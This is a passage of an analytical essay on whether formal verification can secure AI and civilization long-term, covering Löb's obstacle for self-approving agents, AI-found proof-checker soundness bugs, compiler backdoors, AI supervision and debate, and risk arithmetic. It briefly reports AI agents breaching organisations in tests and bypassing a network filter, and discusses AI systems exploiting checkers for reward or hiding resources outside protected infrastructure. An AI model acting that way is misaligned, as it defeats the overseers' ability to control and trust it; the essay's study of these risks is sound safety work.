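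For example, suppose a drug pump gives one dose of at most 100 milligrams every hour, and more than 500 milligrams in a patient's body at once would be dangerous. In the world model, the body removes at least 20% of the drug in an hour. If the body holds at most 500 milligrams just after one dose, then at most 400 remain an hour later, and the next dose brings the total to at most 500. A patient who starts with none of the drug therefore never exceeds the limit, however long the treatment lasts.

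The proof is correct, but it covers only patients who fit the model. If a patient with failing kidneys removes 5% of the drug an hour, the amount in the body can climb towards 2,000 milligrams. The hospital could use a more cautious model that assumes 5% for everybody, but the largest dose it could then prove safe would be 25 milligrams an hour, which might be too little to help a healthy patient. Using a cautious world model thus rules out useful actions, much as a sound verifier rejects safe programs.

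### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most important dangers well enough. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe the world correctly. Computer programs are unusually easy to model because people have written down every rule a program follows. According to Dickson, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules.

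One of Dickson's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and provably never produces anything dangerous. To prove this, we would have to predict what any DNA sequence might do inside a human body. We would also need detailed measurements of the body's starting state, which nobody can take. The machine's makers could prove that it refuses every sequence on a fixed list, but that is a much weaker guarantee. Dickson doubts that AI will supply the missing models and measurements before people need them.

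Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws of physics are complete for everyday purposes, because the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers have precise models of their fields, with design rules for safe systems, and some scientists have begun to write such models in Lean. He also noted that builders can design systems to be easy to verify, so he doesn't regard the halting problem as an obstacle.

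His claim about physics does not answer the objection about biology. Even if the laws are complete, nobody can calculate a drug's effect on a patient from the equations for quarks and electrons. Engineers and doctors use approximations that experiments have supported under particular conditions, and a proof based on such an approximation may fail when conditions change. The point about design is stronger. A bridge builder can use parts whose behaviour is well known, without having to predict how every possible heap of steel would behave.

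When another participant asked whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro described a narrower aim. He wants to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, using software that has no security holes and hardware that leaks no secrets. Trusted machines could also accept a design from an untrusted AI system if the design came with a valid proof. He acknowledged that an AI system might hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure, and thought the most dangerous period would be before all AI systems run on proven infrastructure. His aim resembles what engineers have already achieved with seL4 and CompCert, but achieving it would not prove that an AI system's advice is good or that its plans are harmless.

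ARIA, the British research agency, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop Dalrymple's approach. The original plan included a new organisation to build the necessary AI models. ARIA dropped that part in late 2025 because commercial models were improving quickly, and put more effort into tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. No frontier model acting in the open world yet has the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and his co-authors describe.

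Assumptions about an AI system's surroundings can also fail for reasons much simpler than the complexity of biology. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its network access, according to the Press Trust of India.

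### Would a perfect checker have prevented these failures?

We can test how much Rice's theorem has to do with these failures by imagining that it is false and that the hospital owns a checker that correctly answers every question about the behaviour of every program.

The checker would have found the bugs in Lean's runtime and in the archive reader if somebody had used it on those parts, but ordinary methods could have found them too. Comparing a claimed size with a file's real size takes a line or two of code, and proving that the comparison works is not hard. The bugs survived because nobody had tried to verify those parts. The same is true of most of the bugs in shim layers and compiler front ends.

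The checker would not protect against a flipped bit or a leaky cache, because it analyzes programs and these are problems in the physical machine. It also would not have detected the wrong constant in libcrux's specification. If the hospital asked whether its pump ever gives more than 100 milligrams, the checker would correctly return "no", but a smaller dose could still endanger the patient with failing kidneys.

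Undecidability plays some part in the case of the pump and the other hospital's database, because whether a message causes damage depends on the program that receives it. If a world model has to include any program anybody might write, no algorithm can determine in general which messages are harmless, for the same reason that no algorithm can judge every input to HaltHarm. A builder could assume the worst about unknown programs and block every message to them, which would be safe but make the system much less useful. In practice, ignorance is an obstacle long before undecidability is, because nobody even has a list of the programs an AI system might affect.

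The third step of the argument from undecidability is that every check leaves some chance of running an unsafe system. These failures, like Yampolskiy's doubts about checkers, support that step better than Rice's theorem does. Engineers can also do more about them. CompCert's developer dealt with the front-end bugs by extending the proof, and the hospital can buy error-correcting memory. Nobody has a comparable remedy for the missing specification of harm.

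## Can a civilization verify its own verifiers and their successors?

The hospital trusts a proof because a proof checker accepted it, and Yampolskiy objected that the checker needs checking too. How far a civilization can verify its own checkers depends less on Rice's theorem than on two results in logic, by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, that limit what a formal system can prove about itself. These limits matter most when AI systems write their own successors.

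### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Let T be a theory, meaning a set of axioms with rules of proof that a computer can check. Suppose it includes basic arithmetic, as ZF does. We write T ⊢ X for "T proves X" and T ⊬ X for "T does not prove X". Because proofs are finite texts, we can number them, and T can then express statements about its own proofs. Prov(X) is the statement that X has a proof in T. A theory is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1, so the statement that T is consistent, Con(T), is ¬Prov(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 is then:

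If T is consistent, then T ⊬ Con(T).

Anyone who relies on T wants to know that whatever it proves is true. For a particular statement X, this is Prov(X) → X, or "if T proves X, then X". Löb showed in 1955 that T can establish this only for statements it proves anyway:

If T ⊢ Prov(X) → X, then T ⊢ X.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T ⊢ Prov(X) → X, and let T′ be T with ¬X as an extra axiom. T′ proves that X has no proof in T, because such a proof would make X true and contradict ¬X. If X has no proof in T, adding ¬X to T cannot cause a contradiction, and T′ can prove this. So T′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent, so ¬X contradicts the axioms of T. Therefore T proves X.

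No consistent theory proves that everything it proves is true. A theory that did would prove Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

The hospital can manage with a weaker assurance, which is that T is consistent. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, classify a program's safety as a Π₁ statement, meaning a claim that every case passes a check that always finishes. Suppose T proved that a pump never gives more than 100 milligrams, but the pump gave 500 to a patient of 61 kilograms. The steps of that run would provide a proof in T that the pump exceeds the limit, so T would be inconsistent. A consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, but such a proof would give little assurance, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that one.

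### Checkers that come with proofs

Most proof assistants put the rules of their logic in a small part of the program, the kernel, which checks every proof. Researchers have verified several kernels despite Gödel's theorem, by assuming something extra or by proving slightly less.

HOL Light is a proof assistant with a kernel of a few hundred lines. In 2006 its author, John Harrison, used it to verify a model of that kernel. He proved that the logic is consistent without its axiom of infinity, and that the full logic is consistent if one assumes a further axiom about a very large set. Candle, a version of HOL Light from 2022, is verified down to its machine code. Its developers did the proof in another proof assistant, HOL4, and had to assume a universe of sets that HOL4's own axioms do not supply. MetaRocq includes a verified checker for most of Rocq's core language, written in Rocq itself.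 Its developers assume that every computation in the logic ends. They could not prove this in Rocq because it would imply Rocq's consistency.

Lean needs stronger assumptions. According to Broekhoff (2025), the proof that its logic is consistent assumes ZF with the axiom of choice and, for every whole number n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals. These are infinities so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean so that users can prove things about the checker. It runs 20% to 50% slower than the original C++ checker and can check all of Lean's main mathematical library. Carneiro has proved only parts of it correct, but the work has already uncovered a soundness bug.

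The Milawa theorem prover can replace its own proof checker. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, verified Milawa down to machine code. Its kernel has about 2,000 lines, and the Lisp system underneath has about 7,000 machine instructions, according to Myreen (2019), in *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code*. The kernel checks only tiny steps, which makes proofs extremely long. To shorten them, a user can write a faster checker that takes larger steps, and have the kernel verify that any statement the new checker accepts also has a proof under the kernel's own rules. The new checker then takes over and can approve a still faster one. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because Milawa only has to prove that the original kernel could have proved the same statements, not that they are true.

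### The soundness bugs of 2026

Most proofs still depend on checkers that nobody has fully verified. HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq have each had unsound versions. The Coq project keeps a list of its critical bugs, which by one count had turned up about once a year.

In 2026 people began to find such bugs with AI. Lean's release notes of 22 July listed a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug was not very serious, because an attacker had to run code in the same process as the kernel to exploit it, and anyone who could do that had easier ways to cheat.

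Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The disproof exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain data definitions, according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) warned a security mailing list that the bug let a malicious program prove 0 = 1 without extra axioms and with full checking switched on. According to Lean's notes on the fix, the bug also defeated comparator, the tool recommended for checking proofs from dishonest authors. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

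Another false proof relied on hashes, short numbers that a program computes from longer expressions to compare them quickly. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes how somebody chose definitions whose hashes matched at one stage of the check and differed at a later one. The kernel therefore treated two expressions as equal and then as different, and accepted a contradiction. Twelve checkers in Lean's public test rejected the proof, including Lean4Lean and the repaired official kernel. Version 4.34.0, released in September, fixed three soundness bugs that AI-assisted testing had found.

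Some false proofs bypassed the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a fault in a function that extracts pieces of text. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes a bug in Rocq that allowed a proof of a contradiction, while the command that lists a proof's assumptions reported none. No fix existed when the entry appeared, but Red Hat's *Bug 2523147* (2026) records that the Linux distribution Fedora had a corrected version in October.

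None of these bugs has anything to do with Gödel's theorem. Mathematicians had used the affected systems for years, and someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit such a flaw. The danger comes from people who want a false proof accepted, or from AI systems rewarded whenever a checker accepts their work. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), Paulson imagined a contractor who delivers a "verified" operating system after tampering with the verification. He thought it seemed paranoid to design proof assistants to resist such an attacker, but doing so looks more sensible now. Using several independent checkers helps, because a false proof has to exploit a bug in each, but Kumar's example shows that two may not be enough.

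### A compiler that hides its own flaw

A perfect checker could still fail because of the compiler that translated it into machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a three-step attack of this kind in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

1. Change the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both changes.
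3. Compile this version once, then restore the original source code.

Anyone who reads the source code will now find nothing wrong. But compiling it with the corrupted compiler produces another corrupted compiler. The flaw survives only in machine code and passes to every later version. In the same way, a corrupted compiler could make every new proof checker accept one particular false proof.

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, which he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the hospital has a compiler A and its source code, and wants to know whether they match. It compiles the source with an unrelated compiler B. The result, C, differs from A as machine code because B translates the source differently, but it should behave as the source specifies. The hospital then uses C to compile the same source again. If A matches its source, and compiling the same source always gives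 the same output, the final result should be bit-for-bit identical to A. A hidden addition in A would show up as a difference.

The test can miss the attack if B contains a matching trap, but B doesn't have to be free of other faults. If the hospital repeats the test with more compilers, an attacker would have to have corrupted all of them to escape detection. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler applied the test to GCC, using a compiler from Intel as B, and also detected a deliberately corrupted compiler. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so people still have to read or verify the source. Milawa and Candle avoid this particular problem because their proofs cover the machine code.

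### An agent that wants to approve its successor

Compilers reproduce themselves without reasoning about it, but an AI system that designs its own replacement might have to decide whether the replacement is trustworthy. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a difficulty in making this decision and called it the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose the hospital's pumps are run by an agent that acts only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory T. To approve the successor, the agent needs a proof in T that everything the successor does will be safe. The natural argument for any action b has two steps:

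1. If the successor does b, it has found a proof in T that b is safe, so Prov(b is safe).
2. Prov(b is safe) → b is safe.

Löb's theorem applies to the second step. If T proved it for every b, T would also prove that every b is safe, including a dose of 500 milligrams. So the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the problem as one where an agent that wants to delegate must affirm every judgement its successor might make, but cannot affirm the soundness of its own reasoning.

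The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential statements, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises the more practical objection that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than the probabilities it assumes. The obstacle matters for the strategy of letting systems change only when they can prove that the change is safe. It has no direct bearing on today's language models, which act without waiting for proofs.

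### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZF, let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axiom Con(T₀), and so on. Since safety proofs need only consistency, an agent that uses T₅ can approve one that uses T₄. But after five such replacements, the agent uses T₀ and the sequence stops. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed two infinite sequences in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's theory is weaker than a fixed minimum.

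Alternatively, the agent can apply proof-carrying code to single actions by requiring the successor to supply a proof with each dose. Given the actual proof, T proves that the dose is safe without the general principle that Prov(X) implies X. However, the old checker has to stay in place, and the successor must prove that each action is safe before taking it, which may be too slow for a pump in an emergency.

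A third approach replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The paper proves that the algorithm comes to trust its future self. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement about 90% or more. Löb's theorem does not forbid this because the algorithm does not treat its own judgments as infallible. But the result holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use, so it offers no guarantee to a hospital replacing its software next month.

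### Can certified safety survive the next change?

Löb's theorem restricts what an agent can prove about its successor. Gumbau Mezquita's claim about self-modification is broader, because it concerns every algorithm. In the preprint, a transition operator Φ turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). The function that Φ(x) computes must depend only on the function that x computes.

The central theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every program x, whether x and its changed version Φ(x) have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). This holds if a program that never returns anything is unsafe and remains unsafe after the change, and if Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. Having the same status is then a non-trivial semantic property of x, so Rice's theorem applies.

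Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can predict whether a program known to be safe will have a safe successor, and that only a program whose behaviour stops changing can stay certified. These two conclusions support the fourth step of the argument from undecidability.

The first conclusion does not follow, as the preprint's own example shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ turns each program into one that answers at most on input 0, so no successor is ever safe. If we know that a program is safe, we can therefore correctly predict that its successor won't be. The theorem still holds in this case, but only because it also covers programs whose present status is unknown. For those programs, deciding whether the status changes amounts to deciding whether the program was safe to begin with.

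Under some rules for rewriting programs, no algorithm can tell in every case whether a safe program will still be safe after the rewrite. Suppose the doses that a safe pump program gives for weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on encode the rules of a Turing machine. Let Φ replace that program with the kind described earlier, which runs the machine for one step per kilogram of the patient's weight and gives an overdose only if the machine halts. Predicting whether the new program is safe then requires predicting whether the machine halts, which no algorithm can do for every machine. The hospital can choose a different rewriting rule, however.

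### Accepting a change only with a proof

Suppose the hospital starts with a version of its system that it has proved safe, and switches to a new version only after a checker accepts a proof that the new one is safe. Either a person or the system itself can propose the new version. If no proof ever arrives, the hospital keeps running the current version.

The first version is safe, and each replacement has a proof of its own safety in the theory T. If T is consistent and the rest of the trusted base works, then by induction every version that runs is safe. Nobody has to predict which versions the system will propose. This argument cannot be carried out in T, because it uses T's consistency, but people can make it, and it can be carried out in a theory that adds Con(T) as an axiom.

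Gumbau Mezquita considers a similar scheme and objects that the system would have to halt during every check, and that nothing guarantees the checks in general. But the old version can keep running during a check, and although the theorem rules out a complete checker for the hospital, the induction needs only a sound one. Gumbau Mezquita also states that a chain of certificates, one for each version, never adds up to a certificate of lasting safety, but the induction shows how it can.

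*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any gate that demands proof that an update makes a system better will miss infinitely many real improvements. The paper models such a gate as a Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. The machine rewrites its own code only after it has found a proof that the change raises its expected score. For instance, a new program that answers a question may improve on an old one that never does, but proving this requires proving that the old one runs forever. More capable AI will find more of the proofs that exist, but Kang and Kim prove that a search that always stops after a limited number of attempts will give up on infinitely many provable statements, however good the system that proposes the attempts.

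Testing each update instead can fail without anybody noticing. Moser and colleagues describe a program that can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can now solve only five tasks. None of the updates was an attempt to deceive the test. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

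A proof of safety prevents this kind of gradual loss only in what the specification covers. The pump could become less useful with each version until it gave every patient 0 milligrams, and every version would still satisfy the dose limit.

### A routine that changes behind a fixed filter

For some specifications, the hospital does not need a new proof for each version. Suppose the pump keeps replacing the routine that calculates doses but always passes the result through the filter that caps it at 100 milligrams. Suppose also that the routine affects the world only through that result and that the system cannot alter the filter. One proof about the filter then covers every later version. T can prove this directly because the proof does not depend on what the routine can prove, so an agent could approve such a successor without running into Löb's theorem.

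Gumbau Mezquita's definitions cover this system. Its updates turn programs into programs, and its behaviour may keep changing forever. But the theorem does not apply, because it requires an update that makes some safe program unsafe, and every filtered program is safe. It also requires that a program that never answers be unsafe, but under the dose limit alone such a program is safe.

A different example meets that second requirement. Suppose every version must answer each request with a whole number of milligrams from 0 to 100. Each new version gives one milligram more than the last, or 0 where the last gave 100. If one version meets the specification, so does the next, and the behaviour never stops changing. This would be a bad way to dose patients, but it shows that a program can keep changing and stay certified.

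The preprint concedes that the theorem no longer applies if designers restrict the permitted changes, and adds that this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. Its abstract omits this condition and says that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped evolving. Both pumps are counterexamples to that claim. How much a restriction sacrifices depends on the specification. Enforcing the dose limit rules out no safe behaviour, as we saw earlier, but nobody has a filter that would work for "gives the right treatment".

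A system might also replace its filter or proof checker. A new filter needs only a proof that it enforces the same limit. A new checker can come with a proof, as in Milawa, that it accepts only what the old one could have accepted. A civilization could keep replacing its checkers this way indefinitely. If it wanted stronger axioms, it could not prove them consistent from the old ones, and people would have to judge them on other grounds.

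### Supervisors all the way up

Another proposal is to have one AI system supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations. A supervisor that is strong enough must be a general, self-modifying AI, so it needs its own supervisor, and the last supervisor in any finite chain has none. The preprint applies this argument to several oversight proposals, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

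The argument assumes that a weak supervisor can only observe what the system it supervises does on finitely many inputs. A proof checker reads a proof instead, and a proof can cover every input. The checker can be far simpler than the system that wrote the proof, because it doesn't have to find the proof, and it doesn't need to modify itself. The tower of verifiers can therefore end with a fixed program of a few thousand lines, which people can study and verify.

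The dilemma is more serious when no proof is available. If an AI system recommends a treatment and another AI judges the recommendation, the judge may lack the knowledge to spot a mistake, and a more capable judge is harder to understand. Debate is meant for such cases because the judge only has to follow each side's arguments, but nobody has shown that a false argument would always lose.

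## Does a small remaining risk make eventual catastrophe certain?

Suppose some risk remains after every check, perhaps from a mistaken judge, a flawed specification or a faulty chip. If the risk is the same every century, a civilization that keeps taking it will almost certainly be destroyed eventually, as the last step of the argument from undecidability concludes. That conclusion doesn't follow if the risk shrinks fast enough.

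### When small risks add up to certainty

Let pₜ be the chance of an existential catastrophe in century t, given that civilization has survived until then, and suppose it is always below 1. To last n centuries, a civilization has to survive each one in turn, so its chance of doing so is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Each pₜ already takes the earlier centuries into account, so we don't have to assume that the centuries are independent. The chance of surviving forever is the limit of this product as n grows. It is positive exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

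To see why, suppose first that the sum is infinite. Since 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ, the chance of surviving n centuries is at most e to the power −(p₁ + … + pₙ), which approaches zero as n grows.

If the sum of the risks in each century is finite, the risks after some century m add up to less than a half. The chance of at least one disaster is at most the sum of the separate chances, so a civilization that reaches century m has a better than even chance of surviving every later century. Its chance of reaching century m is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

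The chance of surviving forever may be positive but still low. If the risk is 50% in the first century and halves each century after that, the risks sum to 1 and that chance is about 29%. Existential security requires the sum to be small as well as finite.

A constant risk of one in a million per century halves the chance of survival about every 69 million years. A risk that starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 1% of its value each century is a thousand times larger at first, but the risks over all centuries add up to only 0.1% ÷ 0.01, or 10%, which leaves about a 90.5% chance of surviving forever. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives an example where the risk declines faster, starting at 1% and falling by a tenth each century. Those risks also add up to 10%.

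If the risk in century t is 0.1%/t, it is 0.1% in the first century, 0.05% in the second, 0.033% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but it grows very slowly. After 10 billion centuries it is only about 2.4%. The chance of catastrophe doesn't pass 50% until about 10³⁰¹ centuries.

| Chance of catastrophe within | One in a million per century | 0.1%, shrinking by 1% each century | 0.1% divided by t |
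|---|---|---|---|
| a million years | 1.0% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| a billion years | 99.995% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| a trillion years | almost 100% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| unlimited time | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |

So for at least a trillion years, a civilization could be safer with a risk that is certain to destroy it eventually than with one that probably never will. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will inevitably go extinct at some point anyway, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. Extinction would be catastrophic only if it happened early. If we care about a trillion years, even a constant risk is acceptable when it is small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over that time.

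### Rice's theorem sets no minimum risk

Rice's theorem would imply that catastrophe is certain only if it implied that pₜ can't shrink too fast. It doesn't, because pₜ depends on which programs people run, and the theorem only concerns which programs exist.

Suppose the hospital installs one new pump program each century, and its checker wrongly approves infinitely many unsafe programs. In century t, the hospital installs one of these with probability pₜ, and otherwise installs the five-line program with the cap. Rice's theorem is true whether pₜ stays at one in a million, shrinks by 1% a century or is always zero, so we can't use it to determine which of these situations the hospital is in.

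The chance of ever installing a bad program can be small even if the checker has infinitely many mistakes to make. For example, if the chance is one in two million for the first bad program, one in four million for the second, one in eight million for the third, and so on, the chances add up to one in a million. An attacker who looks for such programs could raise the chance a great deal, but how much depends on the attacker's skill and on whether the verifier is sound.

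Alfonseca and colleagues claim that some error rate always remains, but they allow it to be arbitrarily small, so their claim does not imply that catastrophe is certain. Suppose a civilization can make its risk as small as it likes, and allows 0.1% in the first century, 0.05% in the second, 0.025% in the third, and so on. The risk never reaches zero, but over all centuries it adds up to only 0.2%. This assumes the civilization has the resources for each further reduction, which it might not.

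### One doubt, or a new one every century

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the proof about the hospital's filter is worthless because of a bug in the proof checker. The chance that this bug causes a disaster is then at most 0.1%, however long the hospital relies on the proof, because a valid proof stays valid. Counting the 0.1% again every century would be a mistake, and would make a failure seem more likely than not within about 70,000 years.

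The risk per century also falls with time. Suppose that if the proof is worthless, the filter has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each century. With a 0.1% chance that the proof is worthless, the risk in the first century is 1% of 0.1%, or one in 100,000. Each quiet century is slight evidence that the proof is valid. After 100 of them the risk per century is about one in 270,000, and after 1,000 it is about one in 2.3 billion.

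The fourth step of the argument from undecidability assumes that a civilization repeatedly faces a new risk. This is true of doubts about new software. If the hospital installed a new filter every century, each with a separate 0.1% chance of being worthless, the risk would stay constant and we could learn nothing about the next filter from centuries without an accident. New conditions have the same effect on old software. A filter that has worked for healthy patients for a thousand years may not work for the first patient with kidney failure.

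Most real systems involve both kinds of doubt. If the hospital accepts new versions only with a proof, every version relies on the same axioms and the same checker, so the hospital should count its doubts about the axioms and checker only once. Each new specification or processor adds a fresh doubt, because the specification may be wrong or the processor may not work as described. A civilization can keep the fresh doubts small by rarely changing its most dangerous systems, or by checking each change more thoroughly than the last. Either policy might be hard to maintain if the civilization's members compete.

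### Learning before the worst happens

Engineers mostly make systems safer by repairing the faults that failures reveal. Nobody learns from an existential catastrophe, but the fault behind it may cause smaller failures first. If a fault causes a harmless incident a thousand times as often as a catastrophe, and engineers repair it after the first incident, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is one in 1,001.

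This lowers the risk but doesn't by itself make it keep falling. A civilization that introduces the same number of new faults every century and catches the same share of them faces the same risk every century. It has to keep improving for the risk summed over all centuries to be finite. Learning also doesn't work for faults that give no warning, such as a backdoor that stays inactive until it receives the right signature, or an AI system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

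A civilization also could not confirm from its own record that the risk was low enough. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million per century, it would need about three million centuries without a catastrophe. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot feasibly measure such low failure rates in software on which lives depend. They add that the same is true of systems with backups, because no feasible experiment could show that the backups fail independently.

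### Backups that fail together

Backups are much more effective when they fail independently. Suppose three pump controllers each give a wrong dose for one patient weight in 1,000, and the hospital follows the majority. If their failures are independent, two or more will be wrong for only about three weights in a million.

This is the idea behind N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority of the results. Knight and Leveson tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decided from radar readings whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then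 ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

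The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested whether the angle between them was 0 degrees and forgot that it could also be 180. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these mistakes, since they had already removed its ambiguities after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

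Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it never works, and they warned that their result came from a single small program.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (June 2026), repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. According to Shape of Code, agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs, 23 in each of three programming languages, and 21 failed the acceptance test. Among the Pascal programs that passed, two or more failed together on 426 of the million tests, compared with six expected if failures were independent. For Rust the numbers were 424 and six, and for Python 424 and 57. The totals are so similar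 that programs in all three languages probably failed many of the same tests. Combining several versions still made the results more reliable on average.

Shared faults limit what backups can achieve. Suppose the hospital's three controllers are all wrong for the same one weight in 10,000. The majority is then wrong more than thirty times as often as the earlier calculation suggested, and adding fifty more controllers with the same fault won't help. This should worry a civilization that uses one AI model to write its software, the proofs about that software and the backup systems. But undecidability doesn't cause these shared faults. People and AI systems would find the same problems difficult even if a perfect checker could exist, although such a checker would find their shared mistakes.

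### How long can information last?

Backups work much better against random hardware faults, which are closer to independent. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that an institution run by advanced AI could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution could store a detailed description of its goals digitally, correct errors as they appeared, and keep copies far enough apart that no local disaster would destroy them all.

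Suppose each stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day. The institution keeps a trillion bits in three places, compares the copies every day, and corrects any bit that differs from the majority. An error becomes permanent only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. Over a billion years, we should expect about 250 permanent errors. With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day, and the chance of even one permanent error in a billion years is about one in 80 million.

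Each additional pair of copies reduces the risk by another factor of billions. An institution that added a pair every billion years would face a very small total risk of losing its records, for as long as it had the materials. So random decay does not make eventual loss certain.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A faulty repair program that ran at every site could ruin them all in a day. Error correction also preserves a wrong specification as faithfully as a right one. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate intelligent action could still interrupt such an institution, and these are the dangers that matter most for existential security. The stability could also be a disaster, since a tyranny could use it to last as long as a good government.

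### Landry and Ellen's case against lasting control

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has written several summaries of Landry's work, think that no amount of error correction would save a civilization that had built artificial general intelligence. They use that term for machinery that can maintain itself and make all its own parts without people. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The parts of such machinery wear out and have to be replaced, and over time the hardware and its code come to vary.
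2. Variants whose effects on their surroundings help them to be maintained and copied become more common, as in biological evolution. No part of the machinery has to intend this.
3. Hardware thrives in different conditions from people. It can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures, for instance, and needs extreme heat to be made. The variants that spread will therefore change the environment in ways that people cannot survive.
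4. The machinery cannot prevent this by controlling itself. It would have to detect, model and correct the side effects of its own parts, but tracking the effects of one part takes many others, which have side effects of their own.

If they are right, pₜ eventually rises towards 1. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

One reply is that an AI system that cared about people would foresee this danger. It could design successors whose error correction was good enough that harmful variants almost never appeared, and it would shape the environment deliberately, leaving little to selection. Ellen objects that this assumes the control that is in dispute. Error correction can restore a flipped bit because everyone agrees what the bit should have been. It is much less clear what counts as an error in the behaviour of a large neural network,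 and correcting every bit would not remove a harmful effect already in the original code.

Ellen's objection shows that copying code accurately isn't enough. But accurate copying does weaken the second step, since selection needs variations that are passed on, and the storage example suggests that accidental ones can be made extremely rare. The fourth step has a larger gap. All control is incomplete, but it often works, as when a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking individual air molecules. Ellen answers that temperature is a misleading example, because people depend on innumerable other conditions that nobody could measure and control. That may be true, but the argument needs to compare how quickly harmful changes would build up with how quickly people or machines could notice and reverse them. Landry and Ellen haven't supplied a comparison that would establish their conclusion.

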